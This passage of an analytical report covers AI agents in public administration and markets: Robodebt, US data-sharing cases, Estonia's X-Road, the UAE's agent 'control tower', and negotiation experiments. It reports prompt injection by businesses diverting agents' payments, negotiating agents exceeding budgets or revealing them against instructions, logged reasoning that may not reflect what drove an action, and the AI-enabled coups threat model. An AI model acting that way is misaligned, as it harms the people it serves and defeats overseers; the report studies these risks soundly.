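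A class action followed, and its first settlement, approved in June 2021, was worth A$112 million (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). Two recipients sought to reopen it in 2024 because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence the claimants' lawyers had never seen (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people had registered (The New Daily, *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026), so the compensation averages about A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

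The Commonwealth settled without admitting liability. The anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions made to it cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. Taxpayers have therefore paid for the scheme, while the officials who misled others about it have so far suffered mainly damage to their reputations.

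### The American disputes of 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads, as far as the law allowed, to share and consolidate unclassified records across agencies, give designated officials prompt access to them, and remove internal guidance that impeded this. It also sought access to data from state programs that receive federal money. The order could not repeal the 1988 Act. Under section 9, nothing in the Act authorises a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' computers, but the section does not prohibit them under some other authority.

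Evidence supports the government's case. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, though better matching would recover only part of this. The Act's procedures are also slow. GAO's 2014 review found that a matching agreement with the Social Security Administration took about a year on average, and the match could then run for 18 months. Officials in four agencies' inspector general offices said the long approval process discouraged them from using computer matching. Challengers reply that the delay gives outsiders a chance to object, and that people gave their information to one agency for one purpose. They also fear that officials will use pooled records for more than stopping fraud.

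In the first major ruling, in June 2025, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit by unions and retirees continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the trial court that team members had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

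Federal law keeps tax records confidential but lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give limited information to an agency investigating a crime, if the request includes the person's name and address. In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for such requests. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the current addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. The government argued that the law plainly allows help with criminal investigations. Immigrant and taxpayer groups argued that nobody investigates over a million people individually, and that immigrants would stop filing returns.

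In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington suspended the sharing. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, in a separate case, declined to block the agreement because it read the law as permitting the IRS to disclose addresses. Two days later Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, since ICE's requests had not contained a proper address for those people. The two February rulings are compatible because an agreement can be lawful even when the software that carries it out accepts almost any text in the address field. ICE already held the data, so an order to the IRS could not undo the disclosure, and a judge in Massachusetts separately ordered ICE not to use the addresses.

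The 1988 Act played little part in the tax dispute, because finding people to deport is neither a benefits check nor a personnel matter. A similar gap affects the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), Homeland Security's service for checking immigration status. In 2025 the department connected SAVE to Social Security records, let officials upload long lists of names, and extended searches to citizens born in the United States. States began running their voter rolls through it. Voting is not a federal benefit, so the Act's verification rule probably doesn't protect voters as it protects people on disability payments.

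Texas checked about 18 million registered voters and flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. Travis County officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged in their county had already shown proof of citizenship when they applied for a driving licence. Social Security records are often out of date for people who became citizens after receiving their number, a weakness that had also affected children in Alabama. Flagged voters had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration, so they bore the burden of proof, as welfare recipients had under Robodebt.

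Supporters of the expanded system argue that states have a duty to keep their rolls accurate and that SAVE is a fast, free way to do it. The League of Women Voters and others sued, arguing among other things that the agencies had pooled the records without the public notice that privacy law requires. In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the changes during the case, although she doubted that they were lawful. Like the Supreme Court and the appeals court, she was ruling on an interim request, for which challengers usually have to show urgent harm as well as a good legal argument. People who don't yet know whether a query has affected them have difficulty showing that harm.

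### When there is no single match to approve

The 1988 Act's procedures depend on officials being able to describe a match in advance. An AI agent reviewing a benefit claim might query the tax office and then, depending on the answer, a land registry or an employer's payroll. It might repeat the process whenever a record changes.

| Safeguard | What it needs | If agents query each other continuously |
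| --- | --- | --- |
| Written agreement | A list of data elements, a number of records and an end date | Officials can authorise types of query but cannot list the queries |
| Board approval | A program whose costs and savings the board can estimate | The board can review a permanent service or a sample of its use |
| Notice to Congress and the public | A planned match with a start date | The notice describes the service only in general terms |
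| Independent verification | A proposed action against a person, and the evidence for it | Still possible if the agency can trace the evidence |
| Notice and time to contest | A proposed action against a person | Still possible if the notice identifies the records behind it |

Verification and the right to contest should survive best because they apply to the decision, however many queries came before it. A legislature could strengthen them, and close the gap for single queries, by applying them to any adverse action that relies on another agency's data, whether the data came from a bulk file, a terminal or an agent. But the Act requires an officer or employee to do the checking, so a second agent's review would not satisfy it, and most of the cost that agents are supposed to save would remain.

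In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Michael Santoro (2026) doubts that review at the end of the process is enough. He argues that the important choices lie in a system's design, and that a reviewer who sees only its outputs may approve them without understanding the assumptions behind them. He wants governments to set limits on objectives, data and autonomous action before they deploy a system. Robodebt partly supports him, since officials made the decisive choice, to average income, before the first letter went out. But an official who had asked for one payslip would have found the error in the woman's case above, so review at the end can work if the reviewer has to look for evidence from outside the system.

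Agents make it harder to trace where a decision came from. Suppose the tax office's agent answers a query with "probably working", the welfare agency's agent saves this as a flag, and a housing agency's agent reads the flag and lowers the woman's rent subsidy. The housing agency's letter may truthfully cite the welfare agency's records, but the inference she needs to contest came from the tax office's agent. If she succeeds, the correction has to reach every agency that used the old answer. The Privacy Act of 1974, which the 1988 Act amended, already requires an agency to tell earlier recipients about a correction if it kept an account of the disclosure. With agents, only a log of every query could provide that account, and Estonia's data exchange shows that a government can keep such a log.

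## Agents inside government: Estonia's data exchange and the UAE's federal programme

Estonian agencies have exchanged data through X-Road since 2001. Each agency keeps its own database and requests other facts from the agencies that hold them. Both sides keep a signed record of each exchange. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) set out in 2026 to have AI agents run half of its federal services and operations, and says that every federal agent must connect to one monitoring system. Both governments log in detail what their systems do, but they differ in who can read the logs.

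### How a request crosses X-Road

Suppose an Estonian benefits agency needs to know what a woman earned in March.

1. An official opens her case in the agency's own software. The software writes a request with her personal identification code and the name of one service at the tax office, such as "monthly income".
2. The agency's *security server*, a gateway through which every X-Road member connects, signs the request with the agency's cryptographic key, encrypts it and sends it directly to the tax office's security server.
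3. The tax office's server checks the signature and whether the tax office has allowed this agency to use this service. If it has not, the server rejects the request.
4. The tax office's database returns the figure for March, and its server signs the reply.
5. Both servers store the signed messages with a time stamp, so neither agency can later deny what it asked or answered.
6. If the database is connected to the data tracker on the state's web portal, the woman can log in and see which agency asked about her, and when.

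The Information System Authority (RIA) maintains the list of members, but requests don't pass through the authority. The result is close to the joint audit trail that Reid and colleagues propose for private firms.

Estonians can see when the state looks at their data. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital minister, says the government took online banking as its model, because customers could already see every transaction on their accounts. Swissinfo's *Digitaler Wandel* reports that Estonians can check these lookups at any time and contest any they think unjustified, but the tracker that displays them covers only databases whose owners have connected them and leaves out some lookups, such as those in criminal investigations. It still gives officials a reason not to look people up out of curiosity.

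X-Road's signature proves which organisation sent a request, but that organisation's own software has to identify the official behind it. The signature would look the same if the agency let an AI agent write its requests. The log doesn't show what the agency concluded from the answer. If Estonia had run something like Robodebt, X-Road would have recorded the annual income that passed between the agencies but not the averaging that turned it into a debt. An agent that rechecked the woman's income every night would add 365 lines a year to her list, and with ten such agents she would probably stop reading it.

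### What became of Bürokratt

In February 2020 Estonia published a vision for Bürokratt, a network of government assistants. OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) describes a single point of access that directs people to the right source, so they don't need to know which agency is responsible. Under the vision, as it appears on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe site, the state would also warn people about deadlines and offer services before they ask. People would still choose for themselves in significant matters, "so that not everything is fully automated".

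Bürokratt does much less than this today. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* says it helps people find information about public services and passes them to a customer service representative if it cannot help them. In November 2026 the justice and digital ministry assessed popular AI applications and told agencies, businesses and residents not to use three of them. According to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026), the ministry put Bürokratt, the state's own product, on a "yellow" list.

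Other Estonian projects are also at an early stage. The ministry listed 130 public-sector AI solutions, but the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2026) reports that experts think many of them are not AI. The organisations that answered the auditors' survey had created about 30. Most of these were still in testing and had not brought significant savings, better services or faster decisions. The audit office reports to parliament, so members could learn that the list was unreliable without depending on the ministry to tell them.

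### The UAE's federal programme

In April 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards.

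In May the cabinet assigned the work to individual ministries and federal entities. Each forms a team under its own minister or head to set targets and choose the indicators that measure success, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. That minister or head is therefore responsible both for moving quickly and for noticing when a service has moved too quickly.

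The government launched its first four agents that week. As The National described them:

- The procurement agent helps purchasing teams find suppliers and speeds up their work.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify and review data.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems.

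In most of these descriptions, agents assist officials rather than make decisions autonomously. Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He expected questions of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

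The UAE later expanded the programme. In September the prime minister announced a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants that assess proposed policies, make recommendations to ministers and monitor how decisions are carried out (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026)). In November the cabinet approved a strategy that aims to at least halve the time government operations take, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The cabinet also reviewed the plan for Mira, an agent that the public will use to apply for government services from March 2027.

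The monitoring system is called the control tower. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described it in October at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai, as reported in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He said every federal agent must connect to it and that it logs each action and each step of the agent's reasoning. AI systems and people audit the logs continuously to check that agents stay within their authority. This account is official, but a minister's remarks on a panel are weaker evidence than a published rule about who may read the logs and how long the government keeps them. The logged reasoning may also be misleading because, as Reid and colleagues point out, what a model writes need not be what drove its action.

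Al Olama said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. He also said that the government had mapped all its services and found that about 70 percent were suitable for some use of AI, while a mistake in the other 30 percent would be too risky. Half of all services is about five-sevenths of that 70 percent, so there is limited room to find later that some of those services are also unsuitable.

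He called any decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line". This is hard to reconcile with the plans for Mira, which will handle residence permits and work contracts. Automatic renewal of a permit does no harm, but a refusal can make a person lose her job. The red line would be workable if agents could grant applications and only officials could refuse them.

### Who reads the records

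| Reader | Estonia's X-Road | The UAE's control tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive | Each agency holds the records of its own exchanges | The federal government can see every connected agent in one place |
| Auditor or regulator | The data protection inspectorate can investigate a lookup, and the audit office examines agencies | AI systems and people audit the logs, but Al Olama named no auditor outside the executive |
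| Parliament | Receives the audit office's reports and can question ministers | The Federal National Council can question ministers, but its role is largely advisory |
| Citizen | Can see many of the queries about her | Can follow her own application through Mira |

The control tower can reveal a pattern spread across several ministries' agents, whereas nobody routinely reads all of X-Road's logs together. However, a complete log that only the executive can read helps ministers control agents, but it doesn't help anyone else oversee the ministers. If a minister had the tax auditing agent examine a critic's company, the control tower might record only authorised steps.

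In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen calls the control tower a serious step and argues for adding an audit trail that an auditor can verify independently of the agent and its supplier. She runs a company that sells security for AI agents, so she has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the 2026 break-in at Australia's Medicare portal supports her point. Her proposal would mean a government doesn't have to trust its vendor, but citizens also need a record they can rely on without having to trust the government.

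### Officials who can refuse

Access to the logs matters more as agents replace officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people seeking to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers and clerks can refuse an unlawful order, carry it out slowly, leak it to a journalist or testify about it later. If AI systems loyal to the head of an institution do this work, a small group may no longer need anyone else's consent. The paper is about coups, but the argument also applies to smaller abuses, such as a tax audit of a critic.

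The number of people who handle an unlawful order can greatly affect whether anyone refuses or reports it. Suppose the order has to pass through 50 officials, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 percent. If agents replace all but five of the officials, the chance falls to about 23 percent.

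Real officials don't decide independently, and they often comply, as many did with Robodebt. Even an agency head's refusal may not stop a policy. The acting head of the American tax agency resigned after the 2025 agreement to share addresses with immigration authorities, and the resignation drew attention to the agreement but didn't stop it.

Refusal can also frustrate an elected government. An official who delays a lawful policy because he dislikes it is not protecting democracy, and an obedient agent would serve voters better. But Davidson and colleagues' argument requires only that some officials balk at the worst orders, not that they are usually right.

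Officials' testimony seems easier to replace than their ability to refuse instructions. The Royal Commission on Robodebt had to rely on testimony and incomplete files to work out what officials had known. A log of every instruction to an agent could be better evidence than an official's memory, provided the people it incriminates can't delete it or keep it secret.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

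*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to comply with a broad set of laws even when a principal tells them not to. The law would place duties on these agents without giving them rights. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals. It argues for requiring this design before a government may use agents in sensitive work, because courts and prosecutors often struggle to hold a government liable after a violation.

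The proposal works best when the law is clear, as when a minister orders an agent to delete records that a court has told the ministry to keep. Many real abuses are less clear. Even government lawyers gave differing opinions on Robodebt's income averaging. An agent that refused only obvious violations would probably have sent the debt letters, but refusing whenever a lawyer had doubts would stop much of the government's work.

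Whoever controls an agent may also be able to retrain it, change its instructions or replace it with a more compliant model. For the safeguard to work, someone outside the executive therefore needs to test the version in use. A ruler who can change the law by decree can get around the safeguard even more simply, by making the order lawful first. A human official might still refuse such an order on grounds of conscience.

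Copies of one model also tend to interpret the law the same way, so they may all make the same mistake about a doubtful order at once. Human officials may disagree about the order, which gives somebody a reason to ask a lawyer. If a private company trained the model, the model's interpretation of the law would also limit what an elected government can do.

Even if an agent reliably refused improper orders, it would replace only part of what officials do. If it told nobody, the minister could try another way. Developers could have it report refused orders to an inspector outside the ministry, which would be closer to what a whistleblower does. But the inspector would receive false alarms and confidential material, and would need the power to act on the genuine cases.

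### Whether a person can stay involved

American officials disagreed about keeping a human in the loop at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted permissions and continuous monitoring (MeriTalk, 2026). He also would not let an agent inherit the access rights of the employee using it.

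The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because keeping a person in the loop doesn't have to mean that someone approves every step. Suppose an agent handles 200 cases a day in 15 steps each. Checking all 3,000 steps for 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, more than three officials can do in a working day. If the agent proposes to refuse ten cases, one official could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Reviewing only the refusals would miss wrongly granted applications and harm done along the way, such as an improper lookup, which is where Rojas's restrictions would help.

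Many agencies are not set up for continuous monitoring either. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies. Separate data protection or security units typically reviewed a project when it started or changed, and could veto it, but generally nobody reviewed it continuously after approval. Some project teams cut back their plans before showing them to these units. Because agents cross departmental boundaries and act constantly, the paper recommends moving much of the supervision to the departments that use them, with some central oversight. Six people, all recruited through a course that the first author coordinated, can't represent German government or any other. But matching agreements have a similar problem, since they also assume that somebody can approve an exchange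 before it begins.

### What the EU AI Act asks of public bodies

Estonia will soon have statutory duties on this point, because the European Union's AI Act applies there. The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. An authority that deploys one has to do the following:

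- **Human oversight.** It must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system. The provider must have built the system so that they can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- **Registration.** It must register its use of the system in an EU database. Most of the database is public, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can read.
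- **Rights assessment.** Before first use, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is affected, what could harm them, who oversees the system and how people can complain.
- **Logs and explanations.** It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and a person whom a decision significantly affects can ask what part the system played in it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues note that legislators postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The December 2027 date applies to benefit decisions.

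Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act was designed for systems with stable risks and clear boundaries at deployment. The Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a model, the company that builds a system on it, and the organisation that uses the system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

Product safety law inspired this approach, which works reasonably well for one agency with one system but less well when harm comes from an exchange between agencies. In the earlier example, a woman lost part of her rent subsidy because of a guess that passed through three agencies' agents. The housing agency has to assess its own system and explain that system's role. The guess came from the tax office, but its agent may be exempt from most of the duties because tax administration is not on the list of high-risk uses. No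 agency has to assess the whole chain. A legislature could fix this by requiring a joint assessment wherever one agency's agent relies on another's inference.

### When citizens send agents of their own

Citizens may also use agents to deal with the state. In the Estonian opinion article *kes suhtleb tulevikus riigiga*, Lehari imagines an assistant that notices an expiring driving licence, checks the health certificate, books a doctor if necessary, finds a photograph and submits the application. The agency then needs to know whose agent submitted it, what that person has allowed the agent to do, and who is responsible if the agent makes a mistake.

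Estonian law still lets only people authenticate themselves and sign, so an agent has to borrow its user's entire digital identity. In *oled sa robot või inimene?*, Vlassov says that some people have already allowed this and warns that an agent with their certificates and PIN codes could sell their car, empty their bank account or even get them divorced.

In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give agents their own ID codes so that people would not have to hand over everything (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). A code could specify whether an agent may only read data, may also draft documents, or may make payments up to a limit. An agency could then check an agent's authority before acting on its request, which the supplier in the earlier federal buyer example could not do. But Michal did not explain who would be liable when an agent with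 its own code makes a mistake, according to Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*.

By October a bill was on its way to parliament, and the objections had become more specific. Kivipuur reports in *kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?* that the competition authority said nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of the codes. He also reports that architects of the digital state thought a central register without strong authentication would solve nothing. Kivipuur opposes the whole idea, partly because he thinks people should manage their own affairs, but the architects' objection still seems right. A code identifies an agent only if nobody else can use it.

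Even if every agent can prove its mandate, agents can file more appeals than an office can decide. If an appeals office can decide 1,000 cases a month and agents triple the number of appeals to 3,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 every month. Some of the extra appeals would be worthless, but others would come from people with good claims who had previously given up on the forms. A filing fee would deter both kinds of appeal. The office could use its own agent to sort the appeals, but that agent would be judging arguments that other agents had written to persuade it.

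Public consultations are even more exposed, since anyone can take part. When the American communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single student submitted using software. Checking that one real person was behind each comment would have stopped most of the fakes, but it would not stop an agent from writing a different, well-argued comment for each of a million people who had barely thought about the question.

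The UAE plans to supply the citizen's agent itself. Its AI assistant, Mira, will hold people's documents and submit them on their behalf, and a senior official said it would apply for services "proactively" (Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026)). It will not make a payment without the user's approval, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). This spares agencies from dealing with unknown agents, but it puts the government on both sides of the dealing. The citizen and the state want the same thing in a routine renewal, but a citizen who is refused a permit needs advice on whether to challenge the refusal, and an agent that belongs to the government has a conflict of interest in giving it.

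People without an agent, or with a problem that no agent can handle, still need to reach an official. A Finnish bill of June 2026 would let agencies use generative AI to advise the public, but it keeps the existing right to advice from a human and requires each agency to name officials who are legally responsible for the system (Dawn.fi, *Lakimuutos tulossa*, 2026). The UAE's guidance for agencies promises human support "when needed" (UAE Government, 2026). The Finnish wording is stronger because it lets citizens decide when they need a person. But if officials answer within a month and agents answer at once, most people will use an agent, and those with a more capable one may get more out of the same agency.

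## Agents that bargain for people: marketplace experiments

How much a person gains from a more capable agent depends partly on the other party's agent. Researchers have measured this by giving agents private instructions from different principals and letting them bargain, mostly in simulated markets.

### Unequal bargaining and broken budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied the simplest case, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over one product. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew the budget, which ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over budget, while the seller's agent had to avoid selling below cost. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the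 Qwen family played both roles against every model, including themselves. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products (electronics, vehicles and property) at five budgets each, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. To measure the financial effect of such differences, Zhu and colleagues used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models they compared. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 percent more than in deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14 percent less, and their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, because their costs stayed the same.

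Sellers may have lost more than buyers because of the baseline, in which two strong agents settled only about 6 percent below the retail price. A buyer whose agent paid the full retail price would therefore have lost little. The average baseline deal was worth $1.4 million, which suggests that these percentages mostly reflect property sales.

Some agents also exceeded the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8 percent of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Better bargainers were not always better at staying within budget, since o3 exceeded it in 2.7 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4 percent. A payment system that enforces the limit would block the payment, though the seller might still have a valid contract.

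A spending limit can't stop an agent from overpaying within its budget. When the budget was above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller's agent asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Agents with larger budgets also generally got smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap is automatic, because an agent can only stay within a low budget by paying a low price. But this should still concern public bodies, which often publish an estimated contract value before they buy.

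### Real goods and real owners

Anthropic ran a similar test with people who wanted to trade their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office told Claude what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

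This was one of four parallel runs, and the other three were only for research. Every agent in two of the runs, including the real one, used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which they had. Because people offered the same items in every run, Anthropic could estimate what the better model was worth:

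| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price as seller of the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price as buyer of the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |
| Preferred run, among 28 people who had each model once | 17 chose their Opus run, 11 their Haiku run |

The price differences are about an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus negotiated for the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

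The fairness ratings suggest that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, even though they had a better chance of noticing it than ordinary customers would, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. But 28 people are too few to show whether people can notice it. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, and it is also about what one would expect if a fifth of people could tell the difference and the rest guessed.

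Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic acknowledges that this result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up to Project Deal, employees in six offices each sent an agent to trade a book. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When researchers reran each market dozens of times, the choice of model again affected negotiations more than the instructions did. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners. The same lack of knowledge may explain why an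 agent in Project Deal bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had.

### Hundreds of agents in one market

A buyer with a weak agent might still do well in a market with many sellers if the agent compares their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation built mainly at Microsoft. The larger version had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched the listings, asked about details such as parking, received offers and paid for one. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models.

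The score for each purchase was

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a meal costs $20 on average, so that $V$ is $40. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant with everything she asked for scores 22. If she pays $15 at one without the parking she needed, she scores −15.

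When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total score. Ordinary keyword search lowered the scores, and longer lists of results lowered them further. Going from three results to a hundred cut the total score by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

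Part of the problem seems to be that agents choose too quickly. They chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first of several equal offers doesn't hurt the customer, but when the list of results is long, the first offer is more likely to come from a business that doesn't suit her. Businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food.

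A marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all offers for a minute and then delivering them together, as a stock exchange collects orders for an auction when it reopens trading in a paused share. *Magentic Marketplace* did not test this, but the strongest models showed little preference for the top search results, so it might work. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that existing technical standards for agents cover access, payment and identity, but none determines who gets a resource when many agents want it, which is what auctions are designed to do.

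Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used *prompt injection*, text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The customer would see only a receipt for a meal her agent was allowed to buy.

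### Bad deals that nobody reports

Suppose the ministry's purchasing agent may spend up to 10,000 dollars. It pays 9,792 for servers that a better agent would have bought for 9,600, a loss of 2 percent. The agent stayed within its authority, both parties' logs are complete and the contract is valid. An official reviewing the purchase sees a price below the limit and servers that arrived on time. The ministry would have refused the deal if it had known about the lower price, but nothing prompts anyone to complain.

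Comparing many purchases can reveal the loss. Suppose that prices for similar orders vary with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and that one agent pays 2 percent more than another on average. With $n$ purchases by each agent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $10\% \times \sqrt{2/n}$. A common threshold for ruling out chance is a gap of twice the standard error, which here requires 200 purchases by each agent. A ministry that buys servers once a year would never make enough purchases to find out. A central purchasing office might find out within months. A supplier with thousands of customers might too, and could then learn whose agents pay too much before the customers do.

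Anthropic needed far less data because it could sell the same item again with a different model. Forty-four items were enough to show a $3.64 gap between Opus and Haiku as sellers. A ministry can't repeat a negotiation unless the supplier provides a copy of its agent, but a marketplace that hosts both agents could repeat a sample of deals.

Researchers can also judge an agent against theory. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side bargains as well as it can given its beliefs about the other's private information and updates those beliefs as offers arrive. The comparison shows whether an agent created value, gave it to the counterparty, or destroyed it through delay. But it requires knowing both sides' true costs or values. Experimenters know these because they set them, while a ministry's auditor would have to guess.

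Some problems can be seen only by looking at several deals together. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test in which language-model agents trade second-hand goods, notes that a seller can promise the same item to two buyers in negotiations that each look reasonable. Neither buyer's own log would reveal the double sale, so the test links the agents' conversations to records of who owns each item, its condition and what its seller has promised.

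Price comparisons are less useful for *credence goods*, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), fraud by sellers' agents remained widespread even when agents dealt with each other repeatedly, because buyers' agents seemed to respond mostly to prices. Telling agents to care about others' interests made them more honest but did not improve how they set prices. If a ministry's agent bought server maintenance this way, the ministry could pay the usual price for every repair even though half the repairs were unnecessary, and an auditor would miss this unless someone inspected the servers.

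### Testing agents from different developers together

Two larger projects pitted many agents against each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between those agents. According to MIT Sloan, entrants came from more than 40 countries, some classic principles of human negotiation still worked, and new tactics emerged that are unique to bargaining between agents. Prompts may have mattered more than in Project Deal because contestants refined theirs, while Anthropic's employees mostly made passing remarks in an interview.

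*PieArena* (2026) screened 326 chat models and had the selected ones negotiate business-school cases with fixed scoring rules. It also collected 167 negotiations between people at an elite business school, and concluded that the best models negotiate at the level of MBA students.

Researchers can run tests like these without the developers' cooperation, because most developers sell access to their models. But the model in these tests follows instructions the researchers wrote, while a supplier's actual sales agent has confidential instructions, a minimum price and perhaps a file on the ministry's past purchases. Any of these could change how it bargains.

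The number of pairings also grows quickly as agents are added. If 100 agents can each buy and sell, there are 10,000 pairings, and an update to one agent changes 199 of them. A marketplace could instead test each new agent against ten reference agents in both roles, which takes only 20 pairings. The agent's owner would connect a test copy and keep its instructions secret. Developers would probably learn to do well against the reference agents, so the marketplace would have to replace some of them regularly.

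### What companies already do, and what the experiments leave out

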